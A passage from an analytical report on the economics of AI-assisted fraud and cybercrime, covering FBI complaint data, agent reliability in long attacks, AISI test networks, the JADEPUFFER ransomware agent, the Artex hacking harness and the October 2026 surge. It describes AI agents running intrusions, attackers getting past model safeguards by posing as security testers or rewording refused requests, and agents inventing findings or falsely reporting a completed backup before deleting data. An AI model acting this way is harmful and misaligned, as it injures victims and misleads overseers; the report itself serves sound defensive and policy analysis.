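The calculations so far assume that people respond in the same way however many scammers use AI. Hughes and colleagues found signs that this was already untrue. The signs came from forum discussions of romance fraud and of a related business, in which people sell sexual conversations while posing as someone else. People in both trades relied on ready-made pictures, videos and scripts long before ChatGPT, so they quickly saw what AI could do.

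Forum members used AI to hold more conversations at once and to make a smaller number of conversations more convincing. One described replying with a cloned voice and, in rare cases, making live video calls with a false face. Others found that a complicated question could easily expose an AI answering messages on its own.

Many thought that AI was spoiling the market. They believed that potential victims had become more suspicious after seeing so much automated content, and that some lonely people were talking to chatbots instead. Legitimate competition was also growing, because agencies that manage performers on the subscription site OnlyFans had automated their chats. In late 2025 one member advised another, who worked with a real woman, to advertise that she was real and charge more.

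Both changes would reduce the share of people who pay. In the earlier example, suppose growing suspicion makes each reply one-tenth as likely to lead to a payment. A scammer who uses the implausible story and has people do the talking would go from a profit of $20,000 to a loss of $16,000. One who uses the plausible story and has AI do the talking would still make $8,000. Scammers would then have to use AI to stay in business, but they would earn less than before it existed. The people who filled websites with AI-written articles were in much the same position.

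If a smaller share of replies leads to a victim, the total number of victims may not fall, because scammers might contact more people. Some forum members were instead moving towards fewer, more personal conversations that each brought in more money. AI could help with either approach, so the number of scam messages is a poor guide to how much scammers are earning.

This evidence consists of forum members' beliefs, not counts of victims, and like the rest of the forum data, it includes little about professional groups. People whose business is failing may blame AI for their own lack of skill. Still, people who would gain from better deception are complaining about suspicious customers, which is a reason to think the results of a first encounter with AI may not last.

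### How much reported fraud involves AI

In 2025, the latest full year with official US figures, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints reporting losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. About 453,000 of the complaints concerned fraud, which accounted for more than $17.7 billion of the losses. Total losses rose by 26% from 2024, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. These figures exclude the losses of the many victims who never report them.

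For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI, and it received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI described scammers using AI to create fake social media profiles, identity documents, cloned voices and videos. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the losses in these complaints and $8.6 billion in all complaints, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

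| Measure, 2025 | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Losses | About $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment scam losses | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Average loss per complaint | About $20,700 | About $39,900 | – |

The average loss in complaints that mention AI is almost twice the overall average, but this does not show that AI makes scams twice as profitable. Investment scams, which tend to cause large losses, account for 71% of the losses in those complaints, compared with 41% of all losses.

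The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and most of the volunteers who spent a week talking to an agent did not realize it was AI. Workers in the scam compounds also use AI daily to translate and polish messages. If the FBI could identify every scam that used AI this way, AI's share of investment fraud would probably be far higher than 7.3%.

AI could still have caused a smaller share of losses than it played a part in. A worker who uses ChatGPT to improve a message might have deceived the same victim without it. Some complaints may also mention AI only because the scammer was selling a fake investment in it. Measuring AI's effect would require knowing how much the same scammers would have stolen without it, and complaints don't contain that information.

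The identified AI cases can explain at most about a fifth of the rise in losses between 2024 and 2025. Losses grew by about $4.3 billion, and those cases made up $893 million of the 2025 total. The limit assumes that AI played no part in any fraud in 2024 and that scammers would have stolen none of the $893 million without it. The rest of the increase must have come from scams in which nobody reported AI, whether or not the scammers used it.

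Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, tried to avoid the problem of identifying AI by comparing reports from before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They tested whether the level or trend of reports changed at that date, using about 464 million reports of malicious internet addresses and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams. They present their results as evidence of an association with generative AI. However, the method cannot easily separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of other events around the same time. For example, the large cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed earlier that month, which could also have changed how many people fell for cryptocurrency scams or reported them.

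## Whether AI errors hold back break-ins and extortion

A scammer loses little when an AI agent forgets a victim's name or makes up a fact. Extorting a company takes a longer chain of steps that depend on one another, and the criminal cannot undo some of the mistakes. How much AI's unreliability protects companies depends on what an error costs the criminal. Four kinds matter here:

- **Retryable failures** cost a little time and computing. An example is a command that fails because the agent mistyped it.
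- **Noise**, such as a burst of failed logins, can alert the victim's security staff, who may then shut the attacker out.
- **A spoiled payoff** leaves the criminal with nothing to sell, for example because the agent has lost the key to the encrypted files.
- **Exposure** gives the police or an AI company evidence of who the criminal is, and can end the whole business.

In the profit formula, retryable failures mostly raise *c*, the cost of an attempt. Noise and spoiled payoffs lower *p*, the share of attempts that end in a payment. Exposure adds a rare but very large cost.

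### How errors add up over a long attack

If an attack takes 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95^20). If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 82% of the time.

Retries can help even more than better accuracy. If an agent with 95% reliability on each step notices every failure and can retry once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds about 95% of the time.

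This assumes that the second try is as likely to work as the first. But a model that has misread a program may repeat the mistake, and trying again won't help if the victim has fixed the flaw. An agent may also fail to notice that something went wrong, or alert a defender before it can try again.

| Chance that a 20-step attack succeeds | Steps 95% reliable | Steps 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 36% | 82% |
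| One retry, with every failure noticed and tries independent | 95% | 99.8% |
| One retry, but half of failures would happen again | 59% | 90% |
| One retry, but the agent notices only half of failures | 59% | 90% |
| One retry, but half of failures alert a defender who ends the attack | 59% | 90% |

The last three rows match because each problem removes about half of the agent's useful retries. Allowing more retries barely helps, and at 95% reliability no number of them would raise any of the three success rates much above 60%.

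A criminal can also give up on a target and attack somebody else. An agent that completes 36% of its attacks needs 2.8 attempts per success on average, so if each attempt costs $20, each success costs about $56. A later attempt may also be able to use some of the work from a failed one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target.

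### Invented findings in an espionage campaign

Failures that an AI agent didn't notice caused trouble in a real operation in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

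Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results carefully. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The checking does not seem to have taken long, though. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. If a four-hour job needs ten minutes of review, one person could supervise 24 agents, so checking would become a bottleneck only for a large criminal operation. False passwords are also easy to catch because they fail when tried, though each failed login makes the break-in easier to detect.

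The group wanted intelligence, not profit, so a break-in could succeed without anyone paying. A state-backed team also probably has more resources for checking findings than a gang that relies on each week's income. The case is good evidence that invented findings waste attackers' time, but we can't tell from it whether they would make extortion unprofitable.

### A test network that AI beat every time

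Failures that an AI can retry have since become much less of an obstacle. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for them to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and a later version in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the steps were independent and equally hard, the success rate doubled because the chance of completing each step, retries included, rose by about two percentage points, from 96.3% to 98.4%.

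On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest network so far, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike in the earlier networks, AISI planted no weak route for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models still solved it in every completed run. The run counts below come from *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026), and the median times and costs from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

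| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but it may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have such a streak about one time in 20. Any errors the two Astra models made along the way did not stop them. They formed theories about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools.

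Criminal brokers ask about $8,000 on average for administrator control of a company's Windows network. At $168 an attempt, an agent that could gain such control would be cheaper even if only one attempt in 40 succeeded.

The test conditions make it hard to apply these figures to real crime:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.
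- The network had automated security controls but no staff watching it or responding to alarms.
- A setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively began with a foothold.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

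AISI nevertheless regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do. Models still often fail on real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that the testing company Irregular carried out with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra failed on 62% of 226 difficult challenges. It solved the other 86, about two and a half times as many as the 34 solved by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July.

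AI errors that criminals can recover from by trying again now seem to do little to hold back anyone who can use such a model without its safeguards, and this effect has weakened within months. Criminals who depend on older or open-weight models will still fail more often.

### Noise on a defended network

A network that people are monitoring is a harder test, because any failed step may reveal the attacker. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes exercises in which testers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, broke into organisations to find their weaknesses. Within 20 minutes, security staff at one organisation had cut off all three computers that the testers first took over, and the testers had to abandon that route.

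GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 46 times as long as that, and even its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. But a fast response helps only if staff notice the intruder, and that organisation had other weaknesses. When the CISA exercise resumed on the assumption that an attacker was already inside, badly configured accounts and cloud permissions still gave testers routes to important systems. The Astra models started from a similar position, so their test left out the stage where these defenders had done best.

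An agent that works faster gives defenders less time to catch it, even if it is no quieter. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of catching the attacker in each hour. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would escape 11% of the time, compared with 45% for an attack lasting 15.4 hours. A faster agent might also make more noise per hour, which would cancel some of this gain.

RAND argues that tests of AI hacking should include active defenders, partly because models may soon beat all the test networks without them. Until more tests do, nobody can say how much agents' noise holds them back. It probably hinders them a lot at organisations whose security staff work day and night, and only a little at small companies where nobody looks at the alarms until morning. If so, noise would push criminals towards badly defended victims more than it would stop them. Even when an alarm ends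 one attack, the group can start another elsewhere.

### JADEPUFFER and the lost key

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first ransomware operation run from start to finish by an AI agent. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent entered an internet-facing server through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It collected passwords and keys there, then attacked its real target, a separate database server. The agent already had an administrator's password for that server, and Sysdig does not know where the password came from.

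The agent sent more than 600 pieces of code. Many contained comments in plain English about why it was taking each step and which databases were most worth attacking, which is one reason Sysdig believes a language model wrote the code. The agent was also good at recovering from failures that it could fix by trying again. When an account it had created did not work, it sent a working correction 31 seconds after the failed login.

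The agent then encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and went on to delete whole databases. It had created a random encryption key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The agent could evidently read the output of its commands, so its logs might still contain the key, but none of the captured code tried to preserve it.

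The criminal may not have had any stolen data to bargain with either. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had already backed up the databases to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this. As in the espionage campaign, the agent may have reported a success that never happened, this time before destroying the only copy of the data.

Even a victim who paid might have paid the wrong person. The bitcoin address in the note is a well-known example from developer documentation, so the model may have repeated it from its training data. However, the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions, and its owner moves every deposit out immediately. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions, so it cannot tell whether the criminal controls the wallet or the agent made up the payment details and a stranger collects whatever people send.

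The Decoder's *Jadepuffer is the first agentic ransomware operation* points out that no victim, police force or other security firm has confirmed the story, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. Some accounts also claim more than Sysdig's report does. Axios wrote that the agents negotiated with the victim, but Clark describes only a note with an email address. Negotiation would have been the more important achievement because it is a likely bottleneck in extortion.

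The criminal soon fixed the encryption. Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* on 20 July that an attacker using the same email address had returned with a purpose-built program called ENCFORGE. It encrypts about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, which Sysdig estimates cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. ENCFORGE follows Young and Yung's public-key design, so the criminal should be able to unlock the files. In the ransom note, the attacker tells victims to email for payment instructions, which removes the risk of printing a wrong payment address.

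Gpcode's author took more than three years to get from home-made encryption to a key that nobody could break. JADEPUFFER's operator needed about three weeks, and ZeroFox considers that speed more significant than any of the techniques. The operator only had to stop the model from improvising the encryption each time, which did not require a more reliable model. Once a tested program handles the encryption, every later attack can reuse that program.

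Errors that spoil the payoff therefore hold back a criminal's first attempts much more than they hold back a business that learns from them. They remain a risk wherever the agent has to improvise, such as when it chooses which files to steal before deleting the originals. There is no evidence that ENCFORGE has earned any money. The second attack came through the same Langflow server as the first, and Sysdig mentions text planted for the agent to read, which suggests that the server was a decoy.

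### Why extortion depends on trust

Victims who pay a ransom are relying on a criminal's promise, so they have to believe that paying will work. Suppose that replacing a company's files would cost $100,000. If the company thinks paying has a 90% chance of getting them back, it might reasonably pay up to $90,000, but at 30% it should pay no more than $30,000. If it knows that the agent has lost the key, it has no reason to pay for decryption.

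Ransomware groups that depend on repeat business have mostly kept their word. NCC Group's *We wait because we know you* examined negotiations in which the groups honoured their agreements in every case, although about half of the decryption tools they supplied had problems. Human criminals have made money with faulty software for years, so an AI agent could compete with them without being perfect, as long as it restored enough data for victims to keep paying and their advisers to keep recommending payment.

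Individuals seem less trusting. Voce and Morgan (2026), in *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks*, questioned 33 Australians who had received ransom demands, usually for several hundred dollars. Only one openly described paying. The great majority refused because they did not trust the criminals, and many recovered enough of their files from backups or with help from friends who worked in IT.

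One victim did negotiate, and the criminals offered a small discount and agreed to unlock one file as proof. The victim still did not believe the criminals would unlock the rest. A criminal who had lost the key could not have provided even that proof. Most of these attacks were unrelated to the victim's work, and some of the demands were bluffs, so businesses may behave differently. But if cheap AI leads criminals to attack smaller victims, they will be targeting people who are especially reluctant to pay.

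Careless agents can also reduce what other criminals earn. Suppose that half of all extortionists return files 90% of the time, the other half never do, and victims cannot tell them apart. The average chance of recovery falls to 45%, so the company in the example should pay no extortionist more than $45,000. Reliable groups would lose up to half their income. They could respond by building brands and offering proof that they can return files, as large ransomware groups already do, but newcomers would have more trouble getting paid.

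This effect grows as more criminals adopt unreliable agents, unlike the effect of retryable failures. But it limits criminals' profits more than the harm to victims, because a company that has lost its databases is harmed whether or not it pays.

### Mistakes that expose the criminal

Researchers told Axios that many early AI-assisted attacks contained basic mistakes, such as exposed servers, badly hidden activity and prompts left behind in the malware. Anyone who captured JADEPUFFER's code could read its aims in the plain-English comments. Its operator also reused an email address and a network address, which helped Sysdig connect the two attacks.

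Even a small risk of exposure can outweigh the gain from a new tool. In the invented example, the AI tool makes 100 attempts and earns $3,000 a week, while the old method earns $2,000. Suppose that getting caught would cost the group $200,000, about two years of its old profit. If one AI attempt in 20,000, or about one every four years, leads the police to the group, the risk costs an average of $10 an attempt, or $1,000 a week, which cancels the tool's advantage. At one in 5,000, or about one a year, the tool would lose $1,000 a week on average. A criminal in a country that ignores foreign arrest warrants can accept far more of these mistakes.

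Attackers who use a commercial model also risk being detected by the company that made it. The spies in the 2025 campaign persuaded Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, but Anthropic eventually detected them because of their sustained activity. It banned their accounts and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

Criminals can also retry after a refusal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests that try to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each rewording had an independent chance of success, a criminal would need an average of about 12 tries to get one answer from Astra, compared with two or three from the older model. Twelve tries take little effort, but OpenAI monitors accounts and restricts those it considers high-risk, so every extra try makes a restriction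 more likely.

Of the things that hold back these crimes, the risk of being caught will probably weaken most slowly. A model can become much better at breaking in without its user becoming more careful, and thousands of attempts create many more chances for a slip. Stolen accounts and open-weight models reduce the risk of detection by AI companies, but they do not hide a reused email address or a traceable bitcoin payment.

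### What data from real attacks would show

Known cases probably make AI-run attacks look more careless than they are. Investigators often recognise an agent by its odd comments, leftover prompts or invented details, and an agent that left none of these could pass for a human attacker. Decoy servers avoid part of this problem because they record everything an attacker does, but the attacker faces no security staff there and has no victim who might pay.

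Incident response firms, AI companies and the police hold better evidence. They could compare agent-run attacks with human-run attacks on similar companies, using different measures for different kinds of error.

| Kind of error | What to measure | Sign that it no longer holds criminals back |
|---|---|---|
| Retryable failure | Computing cost per network taken over, including failed attempts | It stays well below the price of buying the same access |
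| Noise | Share of intrusions that staff stop before theft or encryption | Staff stop agents no more often than humans |
| Spoiled payoff | Share of paying victims who get usable files back | Victims of agents recover as much as other victims |
| Exposure | Bans, seized servers and arrests per 1,000 attacks | Agent users get caught no more often than other criminals |

AI companies could estimate the computing cost from the accounts they ban, although they would miss attacks that used open-weight models. Response firms already know whether their clients recovered their files, but they would have to record how much of each attack an agent carried out. If staff stopped 80% of agent-run intrusions and 60% of human-run ones, a study would need about 80 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

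## Whether cybercrime rose with AI capability in 2026

In October 2026, many firms that help hacked companies reported a sharp rise in work, about two months after a free tool for running AI hacking agents appeared online. Other measures of cybercrime did not rise in the same way, although the timing suggests that AI increased crime.

### What researchers can count

Nobody can count cybercrimes directly. Researchers rely on intrusions that security firms detect, victims that ransomware gangs name on their websites, payments that analysts trace, losses that victims report, and calls for help. Any of these measures can rise without the others. On 29 October hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. The theft was only one of thousands of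 incidents, but it was worth about seven times all the ransom payments that Chainalysis had traced for 2025.

Estimates of the total cost of cybercrime are too uncertain to show whether AI has changed it. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI policy institute GovAI, reviews 27 estimates ranging from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. According to the paper, security vendors have a commercial reason to inflate their figures.

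GovAI's own estimate is that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total consists of about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in extra spending on cyber defence. The figures for individuals and businesses come from scaling up a US academic survey and a British government survey, respectively, to the whole world. The estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

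Suppose hackers cost businesses 50% more than usual in October 2026. One month's share of the $200 billion is about $17 billion, so the surge would add about $8 billion, less than 2% of the yearly total. If it lasted a whole year, it would add $100 billion, or 20%. A rise of that size would cross damage thresholds at which some AI companies plan extra safeguards, but the review concludes that the data are too incomplete to detect it directly. A 20% rise would not look unusual either, since the losses Americans reported to the FBI grew by 26% in 2025.

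Counts of the victims that gangs name come out every month, so they are more useful for judging a sudden change. Check Point's count of 2,830 for the third quarter was a record. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the research site Comparitech also recorded its highest quarter, but with 2,627 victims. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) gives Nord Security's count as 2,894, up 8.6% from the second quarter. The highest of these counts is about 10% above the lowest, a bigger difference than Nord's increase over the quarter.

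Much of the year's rise came before autumn. The security company NCC Group counted 749 ransomware incidents in May (SecurityInfoWatch, *NCC Group Report Shows Persistent High Ransomware Activity*, 2026) and 1,073 in August, 43% more (Palmer, *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*, 2026). Check Point's monthly count fell from 1,042 in August to 824 in September, as Pogorelec reports. Check Point's July count of 964 included a batch of victims that a group called DeadLock published together, apparently from older attacks.

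The newest counts come from Data Breaches Digest, a small independent tracker. Its *Data-Leaking Ransomware Report* (2026) lists 1,085 named victims in October, and the tracker lists 1,076 in November. The number of active groups rose from 65 to 85, so the average number of victims per group fell from about 17 to 13. Gangs usually name a victim only after it has refused to pay or missed a deadline, so many of October's attacks should appear in the November count. If extortion had surged in October, we would expect that count to be higher.

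### Black October

People in the security industry call October 2026 "Black October". Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, and most reported large increases in breaches that month. Many put the rise at 30% to 100%, compared with October 2025 or with the rest of 2026. The table gives the main figures from Claims Journal.

| Firm | October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
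| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls from regular customers | Not stated |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Up by around two thirds | October 2025 or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, with no rise in severe incidents | October 2025 |
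| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Flat, but billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

All these firms gain business when companies fear hackers, which makes the flat counts at Sophos and Huntress especially credible.

Calls for help can also grow faster than crime. If 100 victims each call one response firm, and half of them have to call a second because the first is full, the firms receive 150 calls. Sygnia turned away as many companies on 29 October as it had from January to June, so some victims probably appear in several firms' figures. Such double counting could inflate the number of requests, which tripled at the cloud security company Wiz, more than the number of cases firms took on. But the firms would not have filled up without extra work, so the surge looks real even if its size is uncertain.

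Rapid7's answer is more useful for understanding what kind of surge it was. If severe incidents stayed level while the total rose by 41%, the share that became severe fell by about 29%. That would make sense if AI had made it easier to break in but had helped less with the later steps of an attack, or if companies had begun to report smaller problems. At Sophos, the average case took about 23% more hours than a year earlier, an increase that a count of incidents would not show.

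One ransomware gang apparently had more victims than it could handle. An American company told Sygnia in late October that the gang was extorting it, and later agreed to pay. According to Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently," and promised to return when it had capacity.

This is the most direct evidence so far of a capacity limit, because the victim was willing to pay and the group still did not collect. But it is a single secondhand account, and the criminals might have been hiding another problem, such as a missing decryption key or a launderer who had disappeared. The group could also still collect the payment later, unless the company restores its files first and decides not to pay.

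Response firms also have limited capacity. John Hultquist of Google told Axios that firms worldwide were turning away cases (Sabin, 2026, *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*). A company that cannot get help may take longer to remove an intruder and be more willing to pay. A surge of mostly minor break-ins could therefore make the serious ones more profitable.

### Artex and other free hacking agents

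The best-known of the new tools is Artex, a program that connects an AI model to hacking tools and keeps the model working towards a goal. Engineers call such a program a harness. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and the harness to the rest of the car, according to ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026). The user gives Artex a target and an objective, and its AI agents make a plan, carry it out and adjust it when something fails.

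Artex appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in August (Greig, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, 2026). Its developer later denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool and took it down, but other people's copies and a commercial version remain. ThreatBook withdrew a similar tool it owned, CyberStrikeAI, in November after hackers used it, but independent copies are still available (The Hacker News, *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI*, 2026).

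Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 2,557 systems that had hosted Artex, of which 1,608 were live and open to the internet. Some may belong to legitimate security testers, who use such tools with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Others are hidden behind firewalls. These figures suggest adoption was quick, but they do not show whether anyone was making money.

A few busy users could create a lot of work for defenders. CrowdStrike saw one group use Artex to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days, or about 18 a day. If 80 users, about 5% of the live consoles, kept up that pace, they would target more than 40,000 organisations in a month. Even if almost all of those attempts failed, they could set off enough alarms to fill response firms' schedules. Hultquist told Axios that these agents produce a lot of suspicious activity, but that criminals may only need to steal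 something valuable before defenders stop them.

Users of Artex do not seem to depend on the most advanced models. Artex works with any model, and the FBI found that the attackers it examined mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are fairly cheap and capable and showed no visible guardrails when users described the work as security testing. As recently as July, Aaron Walton of Expel said hackers preferred Claude and ChatGPT. The two accounts cover different groups of hackers, but the need for expertise had put people off open-weight models, and a harness that anyone can download reduces that need.

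Some users have also reduced their computing costs. Amazon described an operation in which hackers used Artex to steal keys for AI services, then used the stolen keys to run the agents that searched for more keys. In another campaign, hackers used live deepfakes to try to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. If that works reliably, it could give criminals accounts for cashing out, a step that better hacking does not help with.

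Some of this activity is espionage rather than crime for profit. Microsoft said that Chinese state-backed hackers used Artex in an attack on ConnectWise, which supplies software for managing other companies' computers. Response firms' counts may include such espionage alongside extortion and theft.

### The order of events

In October, researchers also found a set of flaws, about a decade old, in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. They found them with the help of AI models, according to Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*. The table lists the flaws alongside the tools and the incident counts.

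| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May | NCC Group counts 749 ransomware incidents | SecurityInfoWatch |
| July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sysdig reports JADEPUFFER | OpenAI and Sysdig |
| July | NCC Group's count rises by 22% to a new high for the year | NCC Group (2026) |
| August | Artex appears on GitHub | Greig |
| August | NCC Group counts 1,073 incidents | Palmer |
| August–September | Hackers use Cairn, another free agent tool, in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations | Sabin |
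| 8 October | Artex's developer says that criminals have abused it | Greig |
| 21 October | European governments take websites offline because of the PHP flaws | Claims Journal |
| 26 October | CISA lists the flaws as ones that attackers are exploiting | Lake |
| 29 October | Sygnia runs out of capacity | Claims Journal |
| 13 November | The FBI warns about Artex | Greig |
| 1 December | AISI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved its hardest test network in every completed run | AISI |

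Ransomware was already rising in July, before Artex came out, so Artex cannot have started that rise. The surge at response firms came about two months after its release, which would have given hackers time to learn to use it. The PHP flaws came late, and CISA had seen nobody exploiting them as of 21 October, so they are unlikely to explain extra incidents in the first three weeks of October.

The dates are much weaker evidence about the most advanced models. A new one is released every few months, and criminals take an unknown time to adopt it, so almost any rise in crime will follow some release.

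### Why victims are poor judges of AI use

In two surveys, most ransomware victims said that AI had played a part in the attacks. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* describes a survey by the security company Semperis, in which 84% of victims said that attackers had used AI and 44% said that attackers had exploited the victim's own AI systems. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by Proofpoint, which sells email security, in which 65% of victims said AI had made the attack more effective.

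Victims usually see only the results of an attack, which may not show whether AI was used. In the Proofpoint survey, 40% said the attack got through because the first message looked legitimate. A chatbot can write such a message, but so can a criminal who writes fluently or copies a real email. Even the volunteers in the romance-baiting trial, who spent a week talking to an AI, mostly realised it was one only in hindsight.

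A survey can therefore show a high rate of AI use in attacks when the real rate is much lower. In a hypothetical example, attackers use AI in 40% of cases. Victims of those attacks correctly report AI use 90% of the time, while victims of the other attacks wrongly blame AI 80% of the time because they have read so much about it. The survey would then show AI use in 84% of attacks (36% plus 48%).

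Victims may also blame AI for the same reason that, as Collier and Clayton argued, they call attacks "sophisticated". How researchers collect answers also affects how many victims mention AI. Only 2.2% of the complaints the FBI received in 2025 mentioned it. Those complaints were a year older and mostly about different crimes, but victims also had to bring up AI themselves, whereas a survey can ask about it directly.

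Even when the answer is right, "used AI" can mean anything from translating a ransom note, which may not change the ransom, to running the whole attack.

Governments have also begun to blame AI for attacks. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that Britain's prime minister said hackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, and that Canada's government said AI attacks had hit its systems. Investigators with access to the affected systems can know far more than a survey respondent, but early accounts can be wrong. For example, Anthropic first said that one of its models had bypassed a paywall to reach election data in Georgia, then confirmed that the model had used a public website.

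That incident involved no criminals, but Lake includes it in the same wave of October incidents, some of which resulted from human error. Counting every AI-related incident in the news therefore overstates how much criminals are using AI.

Traces of the tools themselves are better evidence. Amazon executives say that some AI hacking tools leave recognisable marks, even though attackers can move fast and blend in (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*). Investigators could use these marks to estimate how many intrusions involved Artex, but they would still have to work out how many of those would have happened without it.

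### Other explanations for the surge

Many experts attribute the rise in cyber attacks to better models. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Forlini (2026) describes hackers as becoming "AI agent babysitters". Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told Axios that open-weight models were getting close to the leading ones and that, combined with tools such as Artex, they were hitting organisations hard. Agents need a reasonably good model to be useful, so better models must be part of the explanation.

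But easier access to agents explains the timing better. The attackers the FBI examined mostly used cheap models, and their situation changed in August because somebody had packaged the rest of the work for free. Exploit kits and booters also spread when people with little skill could use them, years after the underlying methods first worked. Meyers says the new tools exploit familiar kinds of weakness, but faster and against more targets.

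The wave of newly found flaws may have added to the surge in the last days of October. Researchers used AI to find flaws that attackers then exploited before everyone could install the fix. Crime could rise this way even if no criminal used AI.

A few large campaigns could also have produced many of the calls. ConnectWise's customers manage computers for other businesses, so one break-in there could alarm thousands of companies at once. Such campaigns do not need AI. In November, an unknown group used a single web service to infect about 178 major websites in less than a day, including those of the BBC and CNN. Sabin reports no sign that AI played a part.

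More reporting probably also accounts for some of the rise. News about Black October would have led companies to check their systems and call for help over things they used to ignore. Artex is also noisy, and intruders who set off alarms are more likely to be counted than quiet ones. But many victims still say nothing in public. *Ransomware's invisible majority* (Sandle, 2026) reports a 77% increase in ransomware claims that had not previously come to light.

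Nord Security counted 50% more ransomware attacks in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It explains the rise without AI, arguing that police action against several large groups had held the 2025 figures down. But Chainalysis found that claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025 as a whole, so it seems unlikely that the whole year was quiet, although the third quarter may have been.

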